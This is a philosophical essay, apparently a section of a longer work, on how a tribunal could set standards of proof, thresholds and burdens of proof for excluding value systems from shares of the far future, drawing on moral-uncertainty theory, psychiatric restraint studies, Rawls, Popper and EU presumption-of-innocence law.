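Splitting resources between ethical theories can also waste all of the resources. If someone gives half of their money to a fertility charity and half to a contraception charity, the effects cancel out, even though funding malaria nets would have been better than nothing under both of the theories behind the gifts. Someone deciding which value systems to exclude would waste resources in much the same way by using half of a galaxy to help a group expand and the other half to contain it.

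Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a "Moral Marketplace" for such cases. Each theory has an imaginary representative who owns a share of the resources in proportion to the credence in that theory, and the representatives can make deals. In the charity case, splitting the money is worth 0 on both theories and malaria nets are worth 3 on both, so the representatives agree on the nets. Because each representative can spend their own share if they don't reach a deal, bargaining over resources has a natural disagreement point.

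But giving dangerous claimants half a share may be a poor starting point. If the chance of abhorrence is 5 percent, half a share has an expected harm of 2.5 on the suffering-focused view, which is 25 times the cost of exclusion. Like the coin toss, the share is also the same whether that chance is 1 percent or 14 percent.

### Rankings and absolute prohibitions

The discussion so far has assumed that every theory assigns numerical values to outcomes. Some theories only rank outcomes, so they don't provide the differences in value needed to calculate a threshold. MacAskill and colleagues suggest the Borda rule, a voting method that scores an option by how many others rank below it minus how many rank above it.

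For the three outcomes here, the rule scores an acceptable inclusion 2, exclusion 0 and an abhorrent inclusion −2. Using these scores as values gives a threshold of 50 percent. If we add a fourth outcome, in which an acceptable system gets a limited share, the scores become 3 for full inclusion of an acceptable system, 1 for the limited share, −1 for exclusion and −3 for an abhorrent inclusion. The threshold for excluding instead of fully including then rises to 67 percent, even though the ranking of the original outcomes hasn't changed. Borda scores can give such theories a vote, but they don't measure cost.

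Absolute prohibitions are harder to handle. If a theory forbids exclusion whatever the consequences, the obvious value for *e* is infinity. Even a one-in-a-billion credence in that theory would then rule out every exclusion. But someone should presumably also have a tiny credence in a theory that absolutely forbids any risk of assisting an atrocity, which would rule out every inclusion. With infinite costs on both sides, expected choiceworthiness gives no answer.

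*Moral Uncertainty* argues that giving absolutist theories no credence is overconfident, because new evidence could make such a theory more plausible. For example, everyone whose judgement you respected might come to accept it after long reflection. The book adds that infinite values cause the same problem when the uncertainty is about facts, as with a tiny chance of an infinitely good heaven, and suggests that one solution will probably work for both.

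It also suggests treating absolutist theories as mere rankings, or changing which shared judgement is used to compare them with other theories. Suppose we assume that an absolutist and a utilitarian agree about how bad a lie is, instead of how good it is to save a life. Saving a life then has almost no weight on the absolutist theory, and lying no longer has infinite weight. This makes a decision possible, but the absolutist would surely object that it treats the prohibition as just another consideration to be weighed. Kaczmarek and colleagues note that many philosophers doubt whether these theories share any scale, since absolutists divide acts into permitted and prohibited while some utilitarians recognise only better and worse.

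### When the largest stakes decide

A theory with finite values can still dominate. With the theories' values taken at face value, a 2 percent credence in the suffering-focused view lowers the pluralist threshold from 15 to about 7.5 percent. With their ranges made equal, the same credence lowers it only to 14.7 percent.

The philosopher Brian Hedden gives a more extreme example. Suppose a policy would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If we equate a unit of total happiness with a unit of average happiness, expected choiceworthiness favours the policy unless we are more than 99.99999999 percent sure that average happiness is what matters.

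Surely the stakes should carry some weight. If there were a 40 percent chance that eating meat was as bad as cannibalism, and you only slightly preferred meat, you would have good reason not to eat it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt contrast this with Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are about 10 billion billion of them. Many people would find this fanatical, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt aren't certain that it is a mistake. Nash bargaining is less prone to such results than maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but with some disagreement points it produces them too.

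Scaling all theories to the same range or variance prevents most of this domination, but it also erases real differences in how much is at stake under each theory. People who think suffering matters enormously may reasonably object to a formula that gives their concern less weight just because it is large.

High-stakes theories can also favor opposite decisions. If we add the rights-based view, on which exclusion costs 10 per unit, and give all three views equal credence, the face-value threshold rises from 0.4 percent to about 10 percent. Wrongful inclusion is still very costly on the suffering-focused view, but exclusion is also very costly on the rights-based view. With equal ranges, the threshold is 52 percent. Anyone who takes the stakes at face value needs to consider every high-stakes theory they find at all plausible, since leaving out the rights-based view alone would lower the face-value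 threshold by a factor of 26.

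## Who can set the threshold when the judges' own values are in dispute?

To set the threshold of proof for excluding a value system, a judge must decide how good or bad the possible outcomes are, which depends on the judge's own values. The judge also relies on those values to decide whether a rival's plans are abhorrent. A rival in the judge's position would apply different values to both decisions and might well exclude the original judge's values.

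Criminal courts have less of this problem because lawmakers settle in advance what counts as a crime. A prosecutor has to prove that the defendant took the bicycle, not that theft is wrong, and the court can convict an anarchist who sincerely believes that nobody should own bicycles. Someone who accuses a value system has to show both that its holders would do a certain thing with their share and that doing it would be abhorrent. If the accuser is 95 percent sure of each claim, multiplying the two gives a probability of about 90 percent that both are true, slightly less than a cost ratio of ten requires. Witnesses could make the accuser more certain of what the holders would do, but not that it would be abhorrent.

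Even the factual part may not be neutral. *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* (Kahan, Braman and colleagues, 2009) proposes that people fit their factual beliefs to their cultural values, and uses this idea to study the controversy over laws that let American courts order mentally ill people to accept outpatient treatment. If so, people who dislike a value system's aims will also tend to overestimate the harm its holders would do.

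### How each side can exclude the other

Suppose Tomasik's deep ecologists and animal welfarists both want the same galaxy and agree on the facts. The ecologists would fill it with wild ecosystems, including parasites, and the welfarists with tame parkland where no animal suffers. Each side gives its own use of the galaxy a value of 1 and the other's a value of −1, and counts any exclusion as a loss of 0.1.

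For the ecologists, letting the welfarists have the galaxy is worth −1. Excluding them and taking the galaxy is worth 0.9, and even excluding them and leaving it idle is worth −0.1, so the ecologists should exclude the welfarists. By the same calculation, the welfarists should exclude the ecologists. Neither side is wrong about the evidence or the arithmetic. A stricter standard of proof wouldn't help, because each side is certain what the other would do and that it is abhorrent.

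Some moral doubt would help, but how much depends on who gets the galaxy if the rival is excluded. Suppose each side accepts that the other's use of it might turn out to be as good as its own. With the same numbers, the threshold for exclusion is 55 percent if the galaxy would otherwise go unused, but only 5 percent if the judge would take it. A side that is 40 percent sure its rival is abhorrent would therefore admit the rival in the first case and exclude it in the second.

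An old legal rule forbids people to judge their own case. Barring judges from receiving any of the share taken from an excluded value system would remove the temptation to exclude it for gain. But a judge with nothing to gain would still have to put a value on wild ecosystems and on tame parkland, which requires taking a position on whether the suffering of wild animals matters.

### Patients, psychiatrists and students

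Psychiatric hospitals face a version of this problem. Staff sometimes use leather straps or other mechanical restraints to immobilise a patient who might become violent. American state laws generally allow this when there is "danger", without specifying how much. In *Youngberg v. Romeo* (1982), the US Supreme Court recognised that patients have an interest in being free from unreasonable restraint, but told courts to presume that a professional's decision is valid. The people who decide how much danger is enough are therefore among those a violent patient might hurt, and Scurich and John (2011), in *Constraints on Restraints*, call them "clearly not disinterested".

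To find out how much this matters, Scurich and John approached 32 psychiatrists and former psychiatric patients through colleagues' contacts and received 22 usable questionnaires. Respondents said whether it was worse to restrain a patient who would not have been violent or to fail to restrain one who would have been, and then how many of the lesser errors they would accept to prevent one of the worse.

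The former patients all thought needless restraint was worse, and the median patient considered one needless restraint as bad as 141 missed ones. Most of the doctors thought missed restraint was worse, and the median doctor would accept seven needless restraints to avoid one missed. Kaplan's formula gives a threshold of about 99 percent for the patients and about 13 percent for the doctors, though Scurich and John put the doctors' figure at 15. One doctor would have accepted any number of needless restraints to prevent a single missed one, which implies restraining every patient.

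The sample is too small for the exact figures to mean much, but the two groups didn't even agree on which error was worse. Scurich and John suggest that self-interest may explain this, since patients bear most of the burden of restraint while doctors mostly benefit. Lack of experience may matter too. None of the doctors had ever been restrained, and in an earlier study, staff who experienced restraint during their training became less likely to use it. Some of the disagreement might therefore disappear if each side knew more about what the other goes through.

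Scurich and John think doctors and patients should both have a say, so they combine the two groups' medians. The threshold is 82 percent with equal weights, 22 percent if the doctors get nine times the patients' weight, and 99 percent if the patients get nine times the doctors'. Somebody has to choose the weights, and a doctor and a patient would presumably choose differently.

Equal weighting isn't straightforward either, because the result depends on which way the ratios are expressed. The ordinary average of the patients' 141 and the doctors' one seventh is about 71, which gives a threshold of 99 percent. If we invert the ratios first and average one 141st and seven, the threshold is 22 percent. Scurich and John avoid this by using the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which gives the same threshold either way.

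People with no obvious stake in the outcome also disagree. Mossman and Hart (1993), in *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, asked people to choose between being attacked by a man with a knife and being held in a psychiatric hospital. Most preferred three days in hospital, but 28 percent of a group of college students preferred the attack. Mossman (1995), in *Dangerousness Decisions*, nevertheless assumed that almost everyone would rather spend a few days in hospital than run even a 10 percent risk of a serious attack. The students who chose the attack were accepting a certain attack, not a 10 percent risk of one, although some may have imagined getting away unhurt.

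In *Critique of Pure Risk Assessment or, Kant Meets Tarasoff*, Mossman (2006) asked mental health professionals to make a similar choice about hospital stays of various lengths. According to Hylke Jellema's *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, the answers to both surveys varied so much that an average would probably have been misleading. Judges also disagreed when Monahan and Silver asked them in 2003 how likely violence must be to justify a short commitment, with answers ranging from 1 to 56 percent. On Kaplan's formula, the judge at 56 percent gives a needless commitment about 126 times as much weight, relative to a failure to commit someone who becomes violent, as the judge at 1 percent does. *Psychiatrists Lack Crystal Balls to Predict Patient Violence* reports even wider gaps, with the cut-offs in some studies differing by as much as a factor of 100,000.

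Jellema concludes that there is no social consensus for a survey to find. If people can't agree on how bad three days in a hospital would be, they are unlikely to agree on the value of far-future outcomes such as a galaxy full of parkland.

### Adjusting the assumptions until they fit

Jellema's alternative is reflective equilibrium, a method made famous by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people revise their general principles and their particular judgements until the two agree. For a standard of proof, it has four steps:

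1. List the costs and benefits of each possible outcome.
2. Give the outcomes relative values.
3. Calculate the threshold.
4. Ask whether that threshold is reasonable. If it isn't, go back to the first two steps and look for something missing or wrong.

In Jellema's own example, about detaining violent offenders, the threshold first comes out far too low and the values have to change. The method makes every assumption visible, so anyone who dislikes the result can see which assumptions to dispute.

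The fourth step is the weak point for value systems, because a judge's sense of what is reasonable comes from the same values as the judge's numbers. A pluralist might be comfortable with a threshold of 15 percent, while someone who thinks that a galaxy of torture outweighs almost any amount of happiness might be just as comfortable with 0.1 percent. Both have reached equilibrium, so neither has a reason to change their threshold. People without doubts will reach equilibrium fastest, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that fanatics might endorse their existing values even after idealised reflection.

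Reflective equilibrium is still useful as a test of consistency. It would expose a judge who demanded 91 percent certainty before excluding friends and 5 percent before excluding rivals, but couldn't name any difference in the costs of error. However, a judge who already wants to exclude someone can abuse the method by revising the values until the threshold drops below the probability in that case. Judges could prevent this by fixing the threshold before they know whose case is next.

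### Choosing without knowing who you are

Mossman suggests another way to make the numbers fairer. When people say how bad a needless commitment is, he wants them to treat whatever happens to anyone as if it happened to them. He cites Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or even their idea of a good life. The economist John Harsanyi had made a similar proposal in the 1950s, to judge a society as if you had an equal chance of being anyone in it, with that person's preferences.

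This works fairly well for restraints. Doctors who might turn out to be patients have good reason to care what patients think, and nearly everyone dislikes both being strapped down and being punched.

The two veils can lead to very different thresholds for excluding value systems. Harsanyi's chooser weighs each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best average. Rawls's choosers have no such probabilities and protect themselves against the worst position they might end up in. If the worst position is that of an abhorrent system's victim, they would exclude any system that had even the slightest chance of being abhorrent. Mossman rejects a similarly cautious rule for hospitals because they would have to commit everyone. Rawls intended this reasoning for a society's basic institutions rather than for individual cases, but then it provides no threshold for those cases.

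Someone also has to decide who is behind the veil, and value systems differ on questions such as whether animals count. Suppose a wrongful exclusion would hurt a million people and a wrongful inclusion would hurt ten million victims just as badly. A chooser with an equal chance of being any of them would use a cost ratio of one tenth, which gives a threshold of 9 percent. But if the victims are animals and only humans are behind the veil, a wrongful inclusion does the chooser no harm, so no amount of proof justifies exclusion.

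People may not be able to set aside their own values. Rawls thought that people who didn't know their own values would still want "primary goods", such as liberty and wealth, which are useful for almost any plan of life. Thomas Nagel objected in 1973 that these goods don't serve every plan equally well. Shares of the long-term future have the same problem. They are extremely useful to a total utilitarian, but someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering might prefer a veto over what other people do with their shares. A devout believer might object that a rule chosen in ignorance of God's will is badly informed.

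Harsanyi didn't let every preference count. His calculation left out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Most people would agree with that, but it means that Harsanyi had already excluded something before the veil came down, and on moral grounds that a sadist would reject. (The sadist's other interests still counted, so this was a much milder exclusion than losing all say over the future.)

In real life, people may be behind a partial veil of ignorance if they agree on a rule early enough, before they know who will hold power or what they themselves will believe after centuries of reflection. Many might then accept a strict standard of proof as insurance against having their own values excluded. But the standard would have little appeal for the people others have most reason to fear, those who are sure they will win and never change their minds.

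### Excluding only those who would exclude others

Perhaps judges could exclude only those who would exclude others, and so avoid deciding whose values are good. Karl Popper gave the best-known argument for something like this in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He argued that if a tolerant society tolerates even people who want to destroy tolerance, they may succeed. He thought it unwise to suppress intolerant philosophies while argument and public opinion could keep them in check. But he claimed a right to use force, if necessary, against people who refuse to argue and teach their followers to answer arguments with fists or pistols.

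Rawls was more cautious. *A Theory of Justice* argues that an intolerant sect has no right to complain if others refuse to tolerate it, since it would do the same to them. But others may restrict its freedom only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger. So even with reciprocity, we still need a standard of proof that sets how likely the danger must be for that belief to be reasonable.

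The rule also seems to condemn anyone who applies it, because whoever excludes an excluder has excluded somebody. A better version counts a system as intolerant only if it would exclude a tolerant one. This protects people who exclude in defence of others, but it doesn't always give an answer:

| Who would exclude whom | Who is intolerant |
|---|---|
| A would exclude nobody, B would exclude A, and C would exclude only B | B |
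| D and E would exclude each other | Either D or E, but the rule can't say which |
| F would exclude G, G would exclude H, and H would exclude F | No consistent answer |

The ecologists and welfarists are in the position of D and E. If the ecologists are tolerant, the welfarists are intolerant for wanting to exclude them, and the ecologists are right to exclude the welfarists. The same argument works with the names swapped. Asking who started it wouldn't break the tie, because each side would say it was only defending nature, or animals, from the other.

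Reciprocity also has a gap, because a group can do terrible things without excluding anyone. Suppose some sadists want only a galaxy of their own, where they will create minds and torture them, and are happy for every other value system to have its share. The rule would admit them unless their victims count as parties whom they exclude, and deciding whether they do requires a view about whose interests matter. Yet a pluralist who excluded the sadists because of the torture would break the rule.

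Other tests that try to avoid judging the content of people's values have similar gaps. One could test for open-mindedness, since refusing to consider that one might be wrong is a mark of fanaticism. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes a Khmer Rouge slogan that the organisation "cannot make mistakes". But the essay also describes a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi" who is open to changing his mind. Most people would not want to give him a galaxy, even though he would pass the test.

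Reciprocity works best when only one side threatens the other, as when a group has announced that it will wipe out people who are no threat to it. There is a parallel in psychiatry, where a Californian court ruled in the *Tarasoff* case that therapists were responsible for protecting people whom their patients might attack. Mossman came to regard approaches based on predicting violence as ethically questionable, and proposed that therapists should instead have to act when a patient makes an explicit, credible threat. Acting on stated intentions requires less guesswork, but it rewards people who hide theirs.

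### Who counts as reasonable?

Another solution is to leave the decision to reasonable people. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that the basic principles of politics should be acceptable to all reasonable citizens, whatever their religion or philosophy, and hoped to defend this requirement without claiming that it was true. In *The Insularity of the Reasonable* (1998), David Estlund argued that the requirement can't be defended that way.

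Suppose that being reasonable includes accepting that political principles must be acceptable to all reasonable people. Every reasonable person then accepts this principle, and objections from anyone else don't count. But a small sect could pass the same kind of test by adopting the principle that political principles must be acceptable to all its members, since every member would agree and outsiders' objections wouldn't count. To explain why the reasonable group should have authority and the sect should not, liberals have to claim that their principle is true, not just that they accept it. Estlund thought they could do this without taking a position on other philosophical questions.

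A panel of "reasonable" value systems with the power to exclude others would be in the same position. If it chose its own members and defined "reasonable" as agreeing with them, its approval would be worth no more than the sect's. It would have to argue that its standard was correct, and the people it excluded could dispute this.

That doesn't make every such judgement arbitrary. People can only judge moral questions by their own moral beliefs, just as they have to use their eyes to test their eyesight. Laws against murder also rest on a moral claim, and we don't think a conviction is unfair just because the murderer rejects that claim. This circularity is an ordinary part of moral judgement. The ecologists and welfarists can still argue with each other, and either side could change its mind. The welfarists might show the ecologists what parasites do to a fawn, and the ecologists might ask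 whether anything in the parkland is really alive in the way they care about.

The circularity is vicious when nothing could change the verdict. By Bayes' theorem, a judge who starts out 100 percent certain that a rival value system is abhorrent will stay that certain whatever the evidence. A panel has the same defect if its membership rules treat disagreement with the panel as proof of unreasonableness. The demanding total utilitarian, who would exclude even harmless value systems, has a different version of the problem.

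Outsiders can often use the record to tell these cases apart. Judges who use their own values honestly should sometimes admit systems they dislike and occasionally exclude one they had hoped to keep. If a panel has made a thousand decisions and every exclusion has suited its members, outsiders have good reason to doubt its verdicts, whatever standard of proof it claims to use.

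## Who should bear the burden of proof, and can a value system claim the protection of an accused person?

A tribunal judging value systems would have hardly any evidence for or against some of them. A criminal court in that position acquits, because it presumes that the defendant is innocent. The tribunal could likewise admit every system that nobody has shown to be abhorrent, or it could admit only those that someone has shown to be acceptable, as a medicines regulator does with new drugs. It is also unclear whether the presumption of innocence can apply to value systems at all, since it developed to protect individual people.

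### Three things a presumption can do

"Presumed innocent" can mean that the court starts from a low probability of guilt, that the prosecution must produce the evidence, or that the court requires especially strong evidence to convict. A court could adopt any of these rules without the others.

Courts and scholars disagree about what the starting probability of guilt would be. In *State v. Skipper*, the Supreme Court of Connecticut reasoned that presuming innocence would mean starting from zero. Bayes' theorem could never raise that figure, so the court concluded that the theorem and the presumption conflict. Dale (2022) replies in *On Rational Jurisprudence* that a trial makes sense only if guilt and innocence are both possible at the outset. Judge Richard Posner proposed starting at 50 percent, and the legal scholar Richard Friedman objected in *A presumption of innocence, not of even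 odds*.

Starting at even odds, which sounds neutral, protects defendants only because criminal courts require a probability of guilt well above 50 percent to convict. A tribunal that started at even odds and used the pluralist's 15 percent threshold would exclude every value system before hearing any evidence.

A low starting probability doesn't guarantee much either. Dale proves that a juror could start at even odds and still convict on any testimony at all, because the starting probability doesn't limit how much weight the juror gives it. Similarly, a hostile panel could announce a generous starting probability of 1 percent and then treat every pamphlet its rival had printed as strong evidence of guilt.

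When the evidence is strong, the starting probability hardly matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* discusses *State v. Boyd*, a paternity case in which only about one unrelated man in 1,121 would have matched the child's genes by chance. The match raised the probability that the defendant was the father to 92 percent if it started at 1 percent, and to 99.9 percent if it started at 50 percent.

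Laudan (2013), in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, argues that jurors presume innocence by accepting the obvious truth that they have seen no proof of guilt yet, rather than by holding a belief about the defendant. People can't make themselves firmly believe something without evidence, and jurors don't have to believe a defendant innocent to acquit, since an acquittal means only that nobody proved guilt. This also answers Bentham's complaint, quoted at the start of Laudan's *The Presumption of Innocence* (2005), that a court which really supposed the defendant innocent would have to drop the case at once. A court can accept that it has seen no proof and still hold a trial to look for some.

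Laudan would also have jurors ignore the authorities' decision to try the defendant, even though roughly 80 percent of trials end in conviction. A commenter under his post gave a good reason for this. The charge rests on evidence the jury will hear, so a juror who counts both uses the same facts twice. Likewise, if a religion's rivals accuse it because of a passage in its scriptures, a tribunal that has read the passage learns nothing more from the accusation.

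Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish having enough evidence for a claim from having to present it to others. A judge needs evidence to conclude that a value system is abhorrent, but that evidence needn't come from the accuser. Because a system's holders know their own plans best, a tribunal could make them publish those plans and still give them the benefit of any remaining doubt.

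### Counting the favour once

The threshold already plays the third possible role, demanding stronger evidence. A cost ratio of ten raises the threshold from 50 to 91 percent, and the ratio justifies no protection beyond that. Laudan therefore warned against adding more protection elsewhere. *Review of Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* (2009) quotes his advice that the standard itself should contain "every bit of acquittal-friendly bias" a society wants.

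Suppose that 10 percent of value systems are abhorrent and the cost ratio is ten. The tribunal should exclude a system when the evidence is more than 90 times as likely if the system is abhorrent as if it is acceptable. If the judges also try to protect the accused by assuming that only 1 percent of systems are abhorrent, they will demand evidence 990 times as likely. At the true rate of 10 percent, that threshold corresponds to a cost ratio of 110, which nobody chose. With a d′ of 2, the tribunal would then exclude less than 1 percent of abhorrent systems instead of 11 percent.

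The same mistake can favour exclusion. A judge who dreads astronomical suffering might set a very low threshold because of that dread, and then count it a second time by assuming "to be safe" that any unfamiliar system is probably abhorrent.

In *Legal Epistemology and Legal Proof*, Pardo (2026) accepts Laudan's account of the presumption of innocence as a blank slate but rejects his plan to put all the protection for defendants into one rule. Almost any rule of evidence helps one side more than the other, and in the United States several of the rules that help defendants are constitutional rights. A single rule is also not logically necessary, since a legal system could spread the same protection over a hundred rules.

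Pardo also corrects Laudan's claim that the standard of proof only distributes errors and doesn't affect how many there are. With a d′ of 2 and half the defendants guilty, a court that convicts when the probability of guilt is above 50 percent gets 16 percent of its verdicts wrong, while one that convicts above 91 percent gets 29 percent wrong. The extra errors may be worth accepting to reduce false convictions, but a court that accidentally makes this adjustment twice loses accuracy needlessly.

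Pardo is right that the balance between errors needn't depend on one rule. Some protective rules aren't meant to balance errors at all. In a New Zealand case, a court dismissed a charge of possessing marijuana because the police had found the drug in an illegal search, although nobody doubted that the man had it. A tribunal might similarly refuse to read people's private diaries, whatever the error-cost ratio. But somebody still has to work out the combined effect of all the rules, and a tribunal starting from nothing could do this more easily than an American court.

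### The case for presuming inclusion

Liberal philosophers have long held that anyone who wants to restrict freedom must justify the restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this presumption from John Stuart Mill to Joel Feinberg, Stanley Benn and Rawls. Gerald Gaus called it the Fundamental Liberal Principle. Feinberg's version, in *Harm to Others* (1984), is that lawmakers should leave people free unless they have a good reason not to. If the presumption applies to value systems, anyone who wants to exclude a system has to make the case against it, and a system nobody knows anything about gets its share of the future.

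The obvious reply is that a share of the future is a grant of resources rather than a liberty, so declining to give someone a galaxy isn't coercion. Whether this is right depends on how people are excluded. A central authority that hands out galaxies could withhold one without interfering with anyone. But if people can travel to unclaimed galaxies on their own, excluding them would mean stopping their ships, which is the sort of interference the liberal presumption covers.

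Even then, the presumption is weaker than it sounds. The libertarian encyclopedia entry *Liberty, Presumption of* accepts that a high enough probability of significant harm to others can defeat it. The cost ratio was supposed to determine how high is enough. Some people reject the presumption itself. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2018) sees no reason why liberties must be the default, and points out that American officials routinely confiscate property and leave the owner to prove that no tax is due.

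The philosopher Anthony de Jasay offers another argument, based on what each side can prove. An accuser needs to establish only one serious objection, whereas a claimant would have to refute every possible objection. This is a good reason not to demand complete proof of harmlessness, but it doesn't rule out a fixed list of tests, such as whether a value system's holders would allow independent inspectors.

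History seems to support inclusion too. Massachusetts hanged four Quakers between 1659 and 1661, and Quakers went on to organise some of the earliest campaigns against slavery. In about 1785, when English law punished sex between men with death, Bentham argued for decriminalising it in an essay he didn't dare to publish. A tribunal in either period might well have excluded views that many people now regard as moral progress.

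Dare and Kingsbury (2008) describe a similar case from science in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*. Doctors treated it as settled that stomach acid caused ulcers. In 1983, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began to report evidence that bacteria were responsible. One conference rejected only eight of 67 submissions, and Marshall's was among them. The US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994.

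But these examples are selected, because people remember the persecuted views they later came to share and rarely list the suppressed ones they still find repellent. Bavaria, for instance, banned the Nazi party in 1923 and lifted the ban in 1925. The examples also rely on present-day judgement about which views deserved to win. If the other side had won, its historians would presumably have compiled a different list. The record shows that confident majorities have made terrible mistakes, but not how often they were right.

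### The case for presuming exclusion

A company that wants to sell a new medicine generally has to show that it is safe and effective, and regulators can keep it off the market without proving it dangerous. Thalidomide is the classic argument for this rule. Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it from the late 1950s, often for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. In the United States, a reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking the company for better evidence, and the drug was still unapproved when its dangers came to light. She couldn't have proved at the start that it harmed unborn children, but she didn't need that proof to withhold approval.

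Dare and Kingsbury think an uneven burden is legitimate in cases like this. In their example, a householder offers a handyman a ladder, and the handyman wants to know that it is safe. The householder should have to show that it is, because both care more about avoiding a fall than about finding the truth. They explain the presumption of innocence the same way, saying that courts care more about protecting the defendant's rights than about finding the truth. Where people simply want the truth, they think neither side should usually start with an advantage, so they regard the treatment of Marshall and Warren as a mistake.

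A tribunal could keep an open mind about whether a value system is abhorrent and apply a presumption only when deciding what to do about it. If including an abhorrent system could fill a galaxy with suffering for billions of years, the cautious presumption seems to be exclusion.

High stakes alone are a weak argument for caution about admitting a value system, because wrongly excluding one is also worse when a galaxy is at stake. Caution might be justified if wrongly admitting a value system would be much worse than wrongly excluding one, as on a suffering-focused view.

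The comparison with medicines has a deeper problem. Patients refused a new drug go on with existing treatments, whose effects doctors know fairly well, but when a tribunal rejects a value system, its share of the future goes to another system that hasn't proved itself safe either. A presumption of exclusion applied to everyone, including the judges, would leave the galaxies idle until some system passed the test. If the judges exempted themselves, the presumption would favour their own systems.

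The test would also be very hard to pass. A company can give a drug to a few thousand volunteers and observe them for a few years, but no similar trial could show what a civilisation will do over a billion years.

### How many cases the presumption decides

Suppose that whichever side has the burden must show its claim to be at least 91 percent likely. The presumption then decides only the cases where neither side can reach that figure. If half of all systems are abhorrent, the share of such cases depends on the quality of the evidence:

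| d′ | Cases that the presumption decides |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 22% |
| 4 | 7% |

Nobody knows what d′ would be for value systems, but 1 or 2 seems more likely than 4, because the evidence would concern plans that nobody has carried out yet. The presumption would then settle most cases, so who bears the burden would matter more than whether the standard is 91 or 95 percent.

If the burden of proof moves to the value system and the standard stays at 91 percent, the system must be at least 91 percent likely to be acceptable. It then loses its share once it is more than 9 percent likely to be abhorrent, instead of more than 91 percent. The 9 percent threshold fits a cost ratio of one tenth, the inverse of Blackstone's ratio. Because a cost ratio sets the threshold for exclusion, anyone who has already worked one out can't choose freely who has the burden. The pluralist who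 excludes above 15 percent is in effect asking every claimant to be at least 85 percent likely to be acceptable.

When there is no evidence about a particular value system, the decision depends on the base rate of abhorrent systems and the threshold for exclusion. If 1 percent of systems are abhorrent, the pluralist, whose threshold is 15 percent, will admit an unknown system, but someone with a threshold of 0.1 percent will exclude it. If the base rate is 20 percent, both will exclude it.

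### Companies in the dock

The presumption of innocence has at least three grounds. Punishment greatly harms the person punished. A conviction also condemns them, which is unjust if they did nothing wrong. And the state has police, laboratories and money, while the accused may have one overworked lawyer. These grounds are easy to understand when the accused is a human being, but which of them apply to a collective?

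The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/343* (2016) requires member states to presume suspects innocent until the prosecution proves them guilty, and to give them the benefit of any doubt. Officials may not publicly call suspects guilty before then, or present them in handcuffs or cages without a special reason. The directive covers only "natural persons", meaning human beings, not companies. According to its preamble, companies need different levels of protection and it was too early to legislate for them, so they would rely on existing safeguards and future court decisions.

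The European Parliament tried to include companies in the directive, but the Council, backed by the Commission, refused. *The Directive on the Presumption of Innocence*, an article in the journal *eucrim*, calls the result a missed opportunity. The EU's lawmakers justified leaving companies out of a directive about criminal trials by relying on rulings about competition law, where the Court of Justice doesn't treat fines as criminal. Yet most member states had made companies liable to criminal or similar penalties.

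The European Court of Human Rights has generally been willing to apply the right to a fair trial to companies. In *Orkem*, a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must answer factual questions and hand over documents, even incriminating ones, but needn't admit to breaking the law. This may be a reasonable model for an organised value system, such as a church or political party, which could be required to open its files but not to declare itself abhorrent.

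The directive also does not cover administrative proceedings, even those that end in penalties. A tribunal that denied a claimant a share of the future without convicting anyone might be closer to a licensing office than a criminal court, and so might fall outside the directive even if the claimant were an individual.

Excluding a value system harms the people who hold it rather than the system itself. Similarly, a fined company doesn't suffer the way a prisoner does, but its shareholders can lose their savings and its workers can lose their jobs. Calling a value system abhorrent also insults everyone who lives by it, including people who have never harmed anyone. A tribunal could soften the insult by presenting exclusion as a refusal rather than a punishment, much as an examiner can fail a learner driver without condemning the driver.

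The argument from power applies directly to collectives. A large company may have better lawyers than the prosecutor, but a tribunal that could allocate galaxies would be more powerful than any state has been. A small sect would need protection from that tribunal at least as much as a criminal defendant needs protection from the state.

### Can a group be a defendant?

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are agents in their own right. Such a group has goals and beliefs and acts on them, and these can differ from those of its members. Suppose that a church council has three members and will build a hell only if some people deserve endless punishment and the church has the authority to inflict it:

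| | Do some people deserve it? | May the church inflict it? | Build a hell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boris | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the council votes on the two reasons and acts on the results, it will build a hell that two of its three members oppose. A tribunal that interviewed the members separately would find most of them harmless and miss the danger. If it looked only at the council's decision, it could wrongly conclude that Boris and Clara wanted a hell.

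List and Pettit think we can hold a group responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can form a judgement about that choice, and controls what it does. A church with a governing council may qualify, as might an organisation of utilitarians. Utilitarianism itself doesn't, because it can't decide anything.

A group can be a defendant without having all of a defendant's rights. List and Pettit hold that a group's rights should depend on what is good for individuals, so a group could be fully to blame for something and still have weaker protection than a human being. European law treats companies roughly this way.

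The philosopher Will Kymlicka is more sympathetic to group rights. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argues that a culture gives its members a range of meaningful options, and that minorities may need special rights to keep their cultures. He supports "external protections", which shield a group from decisions by the wider society, but opposes "internal restrictions", which a group uses to limit its own members' freedom. On this view, a minority value system could have a claim to a share of the future if it would otherwise disappear under pressure from its neighbours, but it would have no right to use that share to stop its members from dissenting.

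Chandran Kukathas rejects group rights. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he argues that a cultural community is an association of individuals and deserves respect because individuals are free to associate. He concludes that outsiders should not interfere even with an illiberal community, as long as its members are free to leave. Kukathas would tolerate more of what goes on inside a community than Kymlicka would, though he is less willing to grant it special help.

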